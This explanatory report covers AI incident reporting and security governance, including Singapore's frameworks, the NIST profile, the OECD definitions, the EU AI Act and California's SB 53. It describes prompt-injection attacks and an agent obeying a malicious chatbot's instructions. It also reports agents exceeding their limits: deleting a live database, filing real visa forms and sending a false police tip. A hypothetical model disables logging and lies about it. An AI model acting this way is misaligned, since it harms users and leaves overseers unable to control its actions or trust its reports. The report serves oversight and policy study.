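# Incident reporting and security in the governance of generative AI

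## What did generative AI frameworks add to earlier AI governance?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and voluntary guidance that apply to organisations building, selling or using artificial intelligence. The general frameworks of the late 2010s dealt mostly with systems that score, sort or predict. After chatbots and image generators reached the public, governments wrote new frameworks that gave incident reporting and security their own chapters for the first time. Incident reporting means telling the people affected, other companies or the government when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Security here means keeping attackers from stealing, corrupting or hijacking the AI model itself.

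Older AI systems, now called traditional AI, predict or classify from past data. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant and returns a number. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (Singapore, 2024) makes the same distinction, classing logistic regression and decision trees as traditional and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude as generative. Generative models are hard to write rules for because nobody can list in advance what people will type into them or what will come out, and because one model can underlie many products.

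### From developer to end-user

Several organisations are usually involved in getting a generative model to the person using it. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses a system built on that model or offers it to others. The end-user types the request and is affected by the result.

In the case of Claude Code, an assistant for writing software, the developer is the American company Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and builds the assistant on them. The deployer is GovTech, the agency behind the Singapore government's digital services, which rolled out Claude Code in April 2026. The end-users are the programmers who ask the assistant to write or repair code. Claude Code is also an AI agent, meaning a generative model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, so its mistakes can cause unwanted changes as well as misinform people.

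Anthropic can retrain the model, GovTech decides where coding assistants may work, and the programmer sees what the assistant does in a given session. GovTech had started in October 2025 with two similar products. That first phase is described in a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the body behind most of the frameworks below. It was limited to GovTech employees and excluded critical infrastructure and connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to other software. If the assistant wrecked a database, the programmer would probably notice first, GovTech would hold the logs, and Anthropic would be best placed to tell whether the model was at fault and whether other customers had the same problem. Much of the case for incident reporting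 is that no single party has all of this information.

Real chains have more than three links. The AI Verify Foundation also counts the cloud companies that host applications, but it uses "application deployers" for both the company that builds an application on someone else's model and the company that offers it to end-users. In its later chain for agents, IMDA separates these two roles again, listing model developers, platform providers, application makers, tool suppliers and deployers.

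The Foundation starts from the principle that responsibility should follow control, so whoever is able to act should act. It takes the idea from cloud computing, where the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures whatever runs on top. The division depends on the kind of model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a deployer who downloads them has far more control than one who rents access to a closed system. The Foundation wants deployers who download weights to use a reputable site, in case someone has tampered with the copy.

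### Singapore's frameworks, 2019 to 2024

Singapore is a convenient place to see what changed, because the same few agencies wrote a framework for each generation of the technology.

The earliest framework, the Personal Data Protection Commission's (PDPC) *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), had four areas: internal governance, decision-making models, operations management, and customer relationship management. The second edition (2020) renamed the last area "stakeholder interaction and communication" and refined the advice, for instance by adding the reversibility of a harm to the factors that decide how closely a human should be involved. PDPC's one-page summary, *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), advises companies to assign clear roles, train staff, determine how much human involvement a decision needs, and minimise bias in the data and the model.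 Neither incident reporting nor security is among the four areas. The closest items are a line about procedures to monitor and manage risks and another about robustness.

Those priorities were reasonable for the systems PDPC had in mind. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) summarises PDPC's first guiding principle as requiring organisations that use AI in decision-making to make decisions that are explainable, transparent and fair. If a bank wrongly rejects a credit applicant because of a model's error, the applicant needs an explanation and a human review, and the bank can often provide both without telling anyone else.

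IMDA and its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, developed the framework for generative AI together. According to the Foundation's website, the draft appeared on 16 January 2024 and the final version on 30 May. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024) gives the dates of the public consultation as 16 January to 15 March. The framework's nine dimensions are accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. The best practices that made up the whole 2020 framework are now part of trusted development and deployment.

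The chapter on incident reporting assumes that any software can fail, however careful its makers, and that the existing reporting systems in telecommunications, finance and cybersecurity are worth copying. It divides the work into what to do before an incident and what to do after one.

Before an incident occurs, the Foundation wants AI developers to have channels for reporting safety flaws, like those software companies have for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit or that could cause harm. In software, outside researchers look for vulnerabilities, sometimes for a bounty, and report them privately to the product's owner. The owner gets a fixed time to repair the product, typically 90 days, then publishes the flaw and credits the finder. The flaw is often listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that the MITRE Corporation runs and that security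 teams around the world check against their own systems. The Foundation also wants AI developers to monitor their systems so that they find malfunctions before end-users do.

After an incident, organisations need an internal process to report the problem and fix it. The Foundation says that whether they should also notify the public or a government depends on how serious the effects were and how far AI was involved. It suggests reporting to trusted information-sharing centres, like those the cybersecurity industry runs, and to the authorities where the law requires it. It calls a severity threshold for formal reporting "key" but does not set one. Instead, it points to the EU AI Act as a reference and asks that reporting be proportionate.

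In a security chapter of about a page, the Foundation separates ordinary software security, which existing methods can handle, from new kinds of attack on the model itself. Its main recommendation for both is security by design, which means considering attackers at every stage of a system's life, from development through to maintenance. Two features of generative AI make this harder. First, people address these models in ordinary language. Conventional firewalls and data-loss filters restrict communication channels and match predefined patterns, so they work poorly on long, open-ended dialogue or source code. Second, the models are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs, which weakens tests that rely on consistent behavior. The Foundation therefore calls for new tools, including filters that catch unsafe prompts and forensic software that could find malicious code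 hidden inside a model.

The 2024 framework is voluntary, as were the 2019 and 2020 editions, and the Foundation presents it as "practical suggestions" and initial steps. It put incident reporting and security on the governance agenda and supplied terms for discussing them, but set no deadlines, reporting forms or penalties.

### The American profile of July 2024

Two months later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did something similar with its general AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, which it had published in January 2023. The Generative AI Profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) adapts that document to generative models. The public working group behind the profile limited itself to four considerations: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure.

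NIST acknowledged that in mid-2024 there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents. There were only public databases, whose keepers decided case by case what to include. Some based the decision on the amount of press coverage, so a harm that journalists missed could easily go unrecorded. NIST argued that shared records help the parties along the supply chain trace a harm back to its source. It encouraged organisations to log and analyse incidents and to keep version histories, so that an investigator can tell which model was running at the time.

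Information security is one of the profile's twelve risks. Generative AI may make it easier to attack other people's computers, by finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. It is also open to attacks that earlier software did not face. Singapore's security chapter of the same year concentrates on attacks against the model.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

Three terms recur in everything written on this subject, and the coding assistant can illustrate them.

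An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm. For example, an AI assistant might run a command that deletes a live database, taking a public service down for a day.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the assistant proposes the same command, the system requests approval because deletion is irreversible, and the programmer refuses.

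A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not it has caused harm yet. IMDA's framework for agents describes how Google and several Singapore agencies found one when they tested agents that operate a computer by themselves. One agent's job was to check other companies' chatbots for safety. The testers considered the case of a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies, and in some runs the agent followed them and went to arbitrary web addresses. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text that should be data as a command. The test exposed the weakness before an attacker had used it on that system.

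Official definitions draw the boundaries differently. NIST's definition requires the AI system to contribute to an actual harm, so the refused command would not count. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also reserves "AI incident" for actual harms, and uses "AI hazard" for potential dangers. Experts and officials deliberated for more than 18 months to reach these OECD definitions, according to the OECD's post *Name it to tame it*. The choice of definition also affects the design of reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven dimensions on which these systems differ, alongside matters such as who reports, to whom, and whether anonymously.

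### What the 2026 framework for agents adds

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched another framework, for AI agents, at Davos on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the framework was introduced because agents may have access to sensitive data and can change their environment, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment. Compliance is again voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

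The first version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives much more operational detail on incidents than the 2024 text, nearly all of it about what happens inside the organisation. Deployers should log each step an agent takes and set alerts, for example when it attempts unauthorised access or calls the same tool too many times. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, but a serious one should halt the agent until a human has reviewed the problem. A catastrophic malfunction may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. End-users should know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves. IMDA concedes that it is difficult to spot a dangerous log entry in time, because agents act at machine speed and produce enormous logs. In version 1.5, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added that nobody should be able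 to delete the record of an agent's failures.

The framework's four dimensions are bounding risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls and end-user responsibility. None has a heading for notifying governments, the public or other companies. A Singapore deployer still has to consult the 2024 chapter for advice on which outside parties to notify.

The security advice shifts from the model to its permissions. An agent should have the minimum access its task requires, its own traceable identity, and no more authority than the person it acts for. It should connect only to approved outside servers and run code in a sealed environment. Version 1.5 also recommends limits built into the system over limits written into the prompt, because an agent can't use a tool that the system blocks, but an attacker may persuade it to ignore a written instruction. The automation company Dayos, one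 of IMDA's case studies, applied this approach to an internal IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically check it. The agent handles the safest 60 percent of tickets itself, needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent, and doesn't touch the last 10 percent, which includes security changes.

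### Why the two concerns belong together

The AI Verify Foundation gave incident reporting and security separate chapters, but it took most of the mechanisms in the incident chapter from computer security, such as bug bounties, a public list of flaws, and information-sharing centres. This borrowing makes sense because, with generative AI, the incident that somebody has to report is often a security breach.

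Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on a web page, and the coding assistant reads the page while looking something up and sends the agency's passwords to the attacker. NIST noted in 2024 that researchers had already used hidden instructions to steal proprietary data and run malicious code remotely. The agency now has a data breach to report. A good report would also show which defence failed. Perhaps a filter missed the instruction, or the assistant had access to passwords it never needed, or a tired programmer approved the step without reading it. Different parties along the chain would need to fix these failures in different ways. Other deployers of the same assistant may have the same weakness and be unable to learn about it until someone tells them.

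Security controls produce much of the evidence that incident reports depend on. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's collection, runs its payroll through an agent. Hardware checks every action the agent takes, blocks any payment outside its authority, and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter. Each blocked payment is a potential near miss, logged with its date, that might have gone unrecorded without the control.

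Incident reporting and security overlap only partly. Many incidents involve no attacker, such as when a chatbot gives false medical advice or a hiring tool marks down one group of applicants. The two also conflict over secrecy, because an incident report does more good the more people read it, while the details of an unrepaired weakness help attackers. Software companies manage this by repairing the weakness before publishing the details. It is less clear that this works for a generative model, because the developer may have no single faulty line of code to correct and can't easily show that a repair holds for every phrasing of the attack.

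## Why should AI incidents be reported?

An organisation that finds a problem with its own AI system can fix it without telling anyone. The case for telling others depends on what they could do with the information and whether they could have got it another way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 request for advice on governing generative AI, devotes a chapter to the question. It uses the medical term "adverse event reporting" and favours a government-run system in which reporting is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

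### What outsiders gain from reports

Developers test models before release, but mostly for failures that somebody has already thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that real use brings attacks, applications and model behaviour that no one anticipated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) compares its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, most of them involving AI agents, with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases. InjecAgent was designed to study planted instructions, so every case involves an attacker. The catalogue includes 92 failures with no attacker. In one of them, in July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Passing every InjecAgent test would not rule out a failure like this.

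Incident reporting lets regulators learn about failures they didn't anticipate. Bommasani and colleagues argue that if a rule asks for reports of events that harmed people, property or finances, the reports will include new kinds of failure that no one had listed beforehand.

Once a model is in use, the companies that run it hold most of the evidence about it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases contain only what somebody published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect full records of their own systems. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose. The developers scored lowest on downstream impact (how people use the models and with what effect), with an average of 15 percent.

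AI developers can know about incidents that governments would struggle to recognise. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. An official looking at one of them would have had little reason to suspect a language model, but Anthropic had the logs and told the government. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, argues that governments should have a proper process for finding out about novel harms and shouldn't depend on the news.

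One reason to require incident reporting is that existing disclosure rules miss many AI harms. American securities law already obliges listed companies to tell investors about material risks, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company never disclosed that type of risk, even though a vague sentence about the risks of its AI could count as disclosure. The filings covered the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to independent media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Securities law exists to protect investors, so it isn't surprising that it leaves out harms that cost the company nothing.

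Early reports also let other people protect themselves, including those who use different models. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on models from other developers. A report about one product can therefore warn other companies, provided that someone passes it on. Delay reduces this benefit, but reporting deadlines do little to prevent it when a company isn't monitoring its own systems. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a strict reporting deadline would have saved a couple of weeks at most.

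Some problems become visible only when reports from different places are combined. Suppose a model that several hospitals use gets the dose of one uncommon medicine slightly wrong. Each hospital logs a single odd answer and dismisses it. Someone with all the logs would see that the errors involve the same medicine. Sidhu and colleagues find that evidence of problems is similarly scattered along the whole supply chain, from the cloud provider to the companies that build on the model.

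An incident report records who ran the system, what failed and when the company found out, which makes it harder for the parties involved to blame one another. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two precedents for disclosure putting pressure on companies to improve. Injuries declined after mine operators in the United States had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed error gaps in their systems after an independent audit exposed them. In both cases the public could see the information. Under the EU AI Act, however, makers of high-risk systems report serious incidents only to the authorities, so any pressure has to come from those authorities.

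### The comparison with aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. In the United States, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, offers limited immunity to people who report voluntarily. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the AI Incident Database, attributes an eightyfold fall in fatalities since 1970 to decades of improvements prompted by incidents. That figure reflects everything the industry did with what it learned, including changes to aircraft and training, so it can't show how much the reports alone contributed. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays an argument by the researcher Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should copy the aviation system's separation of reporting from liability and its use of independent investigators.

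Medicine resembles AI more closely than aviation does in that companies test a drug or device on a limited number of patients before selling it to far more, and the rarer harms appear only then. The US government therefore collects reports of harm from drugs, devices and vaccines after they go on sale. Medical reporting has a less encouraging record than aviation reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that few of the people required to report bad reactions to vaccines do so. They conclude that reporting works best when the people reporting want the problem solved, or when the law gives them some incentive.

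The AI Incident Database's other model was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, cybersecurity's public list of flaws. McGregor (2026), who founded the database, now argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that governments should begin with security reporting, because officials have decades of practice in handling security data and companies resist it less. A company's report of a security flaw, McGregor argues, doesn't read like an admission that it harmed a customer.

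The experience of all three industries supports the claim that organisations repeat one another's mistakes when nobody keeps a shared record. The analogy with AI is weaker when applied to the incidents being recorded. Air crash investigators know what a flight is supposed to do, but a general model can be used in many settings, so AI has no obvious equivalent of the investigator who has seen similar failures before. McGregor's examples of AI failures include a camera that mistook the lettering on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swapping software that got past a financial company's identity check. An expert on any one of these may have nothing useful to say about the others.

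AI models also change faster than aircraft. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's published tests to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded as it should to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimates are about 40 percent up to July 2025, 80 percent in August and September, and 92 percent from October to December. A report from June would have described a model that most users no longer had by the autumn. It could still have been useful, especially to developers with similar models, but only if it named the exact version.

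A third difference is that airlines publish how many flights they operate, while outsiders rarely know how many times people have used an AI system. This makes it hard to turn a list of AI incidents into a rate.

### What the public databases contain

For most of the past decade, the only shared records of AI incidents have been voluntary. McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Members of the public send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors group them into incidents. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Mengesha and colleagues found that just 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

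The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is broader because its editors also accept controversies and failures of simpler algorithms. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 1,478 entries from it.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is by far the largest collection, with about 19,533 entries in early December 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find events in the news and sort them into incidents and hazards. Hazards dated 1 December range from a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe out asset values to a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. A breach of Canadian government networks appears to be listed twice, once on its own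 and once in an entry with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain. According to Mengesha and colleagues, one cause of duplicates is that the software groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can look like a new one.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases, removed duplicates and dropped OECD entries in which AI hadn't contributed to an actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The OECD's monitor was the only source for 6,129 of them.

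Even the merged list leaves out many incidents. An event is listed only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells someone who will publish it. Mengesha and colleagues think this will probably happen when an American chatbot says something shocking. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language as a case where it won't. No single applicant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist hears of it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

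### Why the counts can mislead

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts, and suggest a remedy for each.

- **Inconsistent units.** Databases define incidents differently, and one entry may stand for a single death or for thousands of conversations. The remedy is to fix the question before counting: who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event counts, and over what period.
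- **Popularity looks like danger.** A count rises when a system becomes more harmful, and it also rises when more people use the same system. Analysts should therefore estimate harm and use separately.
- **Silence looks like safety.** Where nobody collects data, the count is zero. Analysts should grade their evidence and decline to give an answer when it is too thin.
- **Totals follow reporting habits.** A burst of press interest adds incidents without any change in the world. Comparing two periods is safer than relying on one total, because a steady bias cancels out.

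The last remedy works only if the bias is steady, and often it isn't. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, explains that reports of fake election videos there led him to search back through the local press. He warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

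The main case study by Mengesha and colleagues illustrates the second problem. It examines how often chatbots encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans turned to them for support. The databases suggest a steep rise. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor.

They then estimated how many such conversations took place. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that share to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots. For the share of bad responses, they used the ChatGPT figures above.

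| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 | down 44 percent |

More people received a harmful response in 2025, but each conversation was much less likely to contain one. The rising total may justify more crisis services, while the falling rate suggests the changes to the models were helping and developers should keep them.

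The estimates are rough because they assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. The figure of 60 in 100 is also probably too high for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging ones. Allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59 percent probability that use was growing while harm per use fell, 10 percent that both measures were getting worse, and 32 percent that the data were inconclusive. OpenAI chose to publish the key figures, but Google had released nothing comparable for Gemini by May 2026. Correcting a misleading incident count can thus require information that developers hold and governments lack.

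Incident reports are good evidence of what can go wrong and how, but poor evidence of how often it does. Kumar and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their catalogue of agent failures, in which 38 percent of the records involve real harm. That percentage is not a risk estimate, because it depends on the mix of sources. Of the 202 records that describe attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, 179 involve real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 that come from researchers disclosing flaws or demonstrating attacks. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall percentage would fall without anyone being safer. NASA similarly warns that its aviation reports cannot show how often something happens.

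### The case against

Reporting costs money, mostly for those who review the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They think the benefits will probably be far larger, though they acknowledge that estimates of what cyber incidents cost vary widely. They also note that a company bears reporting costs only after an incident, and already has much of the information on file. A scheme for a handful of AI developers would presumably cost much less than CISA's. The cost rises as the rules cover more companies and less serious incidents.

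Too many reports can also bury the important ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want to start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and extend it later. A short list will miss harms that are slight in each case but serious in total, so some researchers want companies to report everything. Experience with securities filings favours the short list. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research on what companies told investors about cybersecurity risks. At first, the disclosures were somewhat informative, because companies that disclosed such risks were more likely to suffer a breach later. After the regulator issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing the risks whether or not they were much exposed, and the link weakened. Those disclosures concerned possible events, and reports of actual incidents are harder to pad. Still, a company that fears a penalty for leaving something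 out has a strong incentive to report too much.

Companies also worry about what a report might reveal to competitors and attackers. Bommasani and colleagues propose letting companies report confidentially to the government and sending details of a flaw first to those who can fix it. They see little danger in publishing general information about risks, especially those already seen in other models. Their approach assumes that the government can keep the reports secure.

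Confidentiality offers less protection against lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar cases pending. McGregor argues that, with companies facing such lawsuits, a frank account of what went wrong would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so the companies that understand AI failures best are also the most reluctant to write them down. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This may well make a company's own products safer, but it doesn't help a competitor with the same flaw. Safe harbours address the problem more directly by shielding those who report in good faith from some legal consequences.

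The strongest objection is that collecting reports doesn't in itself make anyone safer. Sidhu and colleagues accept this, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the related charge of "transparency washing", where disclosure becomes a substitute for change. Allmendinger and colleagues offer some evidence for the worry, finding that only 1 percent of the incidents they matched led the company to revise its risk disclosures with that incident in mind. Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments should decide in advance who will analyse the reports and what they will do with the results, and that existing regulators could often act under their current powers. Little of this was in place by mid-2026. McGregor wrote in June that the EU and California had made some reports compulsory, but that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute them at scale did not yet exist. In October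 the White House's AI task force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to the federal government.

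## Which events count as reportable incidents?

Whether a company must report an event depends on the definition of an incident, and the main definitions differ a good deal. The OECD and the AI Incident Database use theirs to decide what goes into public records. Two other definitions create legal duties to report, for a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act and a "critical safety incident" in California, New York and Illinois.

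The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. It may also be a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. The OECD uses a second term, "serious AI incident", for more severe cases of each type of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes both definitions, and the Act's own wording is very close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. The AI Incident Database defines incidents more broadly. In the version that Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated".

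| Definition | Must harm have happened? | How severe must it be? | Is an indirect cause enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | Any harm on the list | Yes |
| OECD, "serious AI incident" | Yes | Death or serious harm; for infrastructure, also irreversible | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm counts | No minimum | Yes, the AI system need only be "implicated" |
| EU, "serious incident" | Yes, though a breach of rights law is enough | Death or serious harm; for infrastructure, also irreversible; no stated minimum for rights | Yes |
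| Three US states, "critical safety incident" | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | Any bodily injury in some cases, more than 50 people or $1 billion in others | The laws don't say |

The EU definition omits harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. It also omits the word "serious" before breaches of fundamental rights, so on a literal reading a single unlawful decision about one person would count as reportable.

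Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these laws defines the word "incident" on its own. The European Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance the provider documented. (In the Act, a provider is whoever places a system on the market under its own name.) Examples include misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. These are reportable only if one of the listed harms follows.

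The EU definition, in Article 3(49), refers only to AI systems. It fits a finished product such as a hiring tool better than a general model that other companies build on. For the most capable general models, the Commission refers providers to a Code of Practice and separate guidelines. It has also issued a separate reporting template for them, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. How well the rules fit these models is still uncertain. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

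### The state definition

California wrote the definition that all three states now use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
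- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and two further conditions hold.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in "a single incident", to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human supervision, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law excludes risks from information that people could have found elsewhere and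 from lawful activity of the federal government.

These thresholds are very uneven. A developer has to report losing control of a model if a bystander breaks a wrist as a result. But it doesn't have to report an unsupervised model that hacks a payment network and does $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way described in the last item.

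The law doesn't define "loss of control". A robot that runs on a frontier model, ignores a command to stop and injures someone would presumably qualify. A chatbot that gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine presumably wouldn't, because people could still direct it and switch it off. Many events fall between these cases, and the developer is the first to decide whether they qualify.

The law also does not specify whether an indirect cause is enough. It uses the phrases "results in", "causing" and "materially contribute". But stolen weights harm people only through how someone later uses them, so the item on theft makes little sense unless it allows for at least one step between the theft and the harm.

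Deception is the only item that doesn't require harm, but its conditions are demanding and must all be met. Suppose a developer uses its own model to maintain internal software. The model switches off the logging that lets staff check its work, then tells them that logging is on. The model has used a deceptive technique against the developer, and the effect is to subvert monitoring. If it had switched off the logging openly or lied only to a customer, the conditions would not be met, because it would not have deceived the developer.

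The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If the developer had set up the job to see whether the model would cheat, the event wouldn't count. But deception that turned up unexpectedly in an ordinary test of coding skill could still be reportable.

Finally, the model must have deceived the developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". So the developer has to connect one false statement about logging with a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The law gives no baseline for measuring the increase. Some filter makes sense, because language models constantly say false things and a state office couldn't use a report on each one. But this filter relies on the developer's judgement of its own model, and a developer that thinks the model simply made a mistake may conclude that it has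 nothing to report.

### New York, Illinois and a second Californian definition

New York's original definition, in the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, tied safety incidents to "critical harm", which Sidhu and colleagues describe as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that the harm had to be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct and that the conduct had to be a substantial factor in it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's four items. It also states that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage, so it can't push an event over the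 $1 billion threshold.

Illinois followed in 2026. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same four items, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted law's definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states. Developers can therefore apply one test in all three states, but an event that falls outside California's definition also falls outside those of New York and Illinois.

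California's whistleblower protections contain a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident". In the text that FindLaw publishes, the theft of model weights counts if it leads to damage to or loss of property, even if nobody is injured. The definition also covers all foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models), including those below the computing threshold for frontier models. An event can therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules without being one that the developer must report to the state.

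### How the Commission reads "directly or indirectly"

The EU definition is broader than the states' but vaguer, and which events count depends largely on how the authorities interpret it. The European Commission's draft guidance covers high-risk systems, meaning AI used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, credit or medical devices.

The Commission considers an incident or malfunction to have caused harm if the harm would not have happened, in the form it did, without it. A likely causal link is enough. The harm can also result from someone else's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a doctor relies on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical image, and the patient receives the wrong diagnosis or treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the rest.

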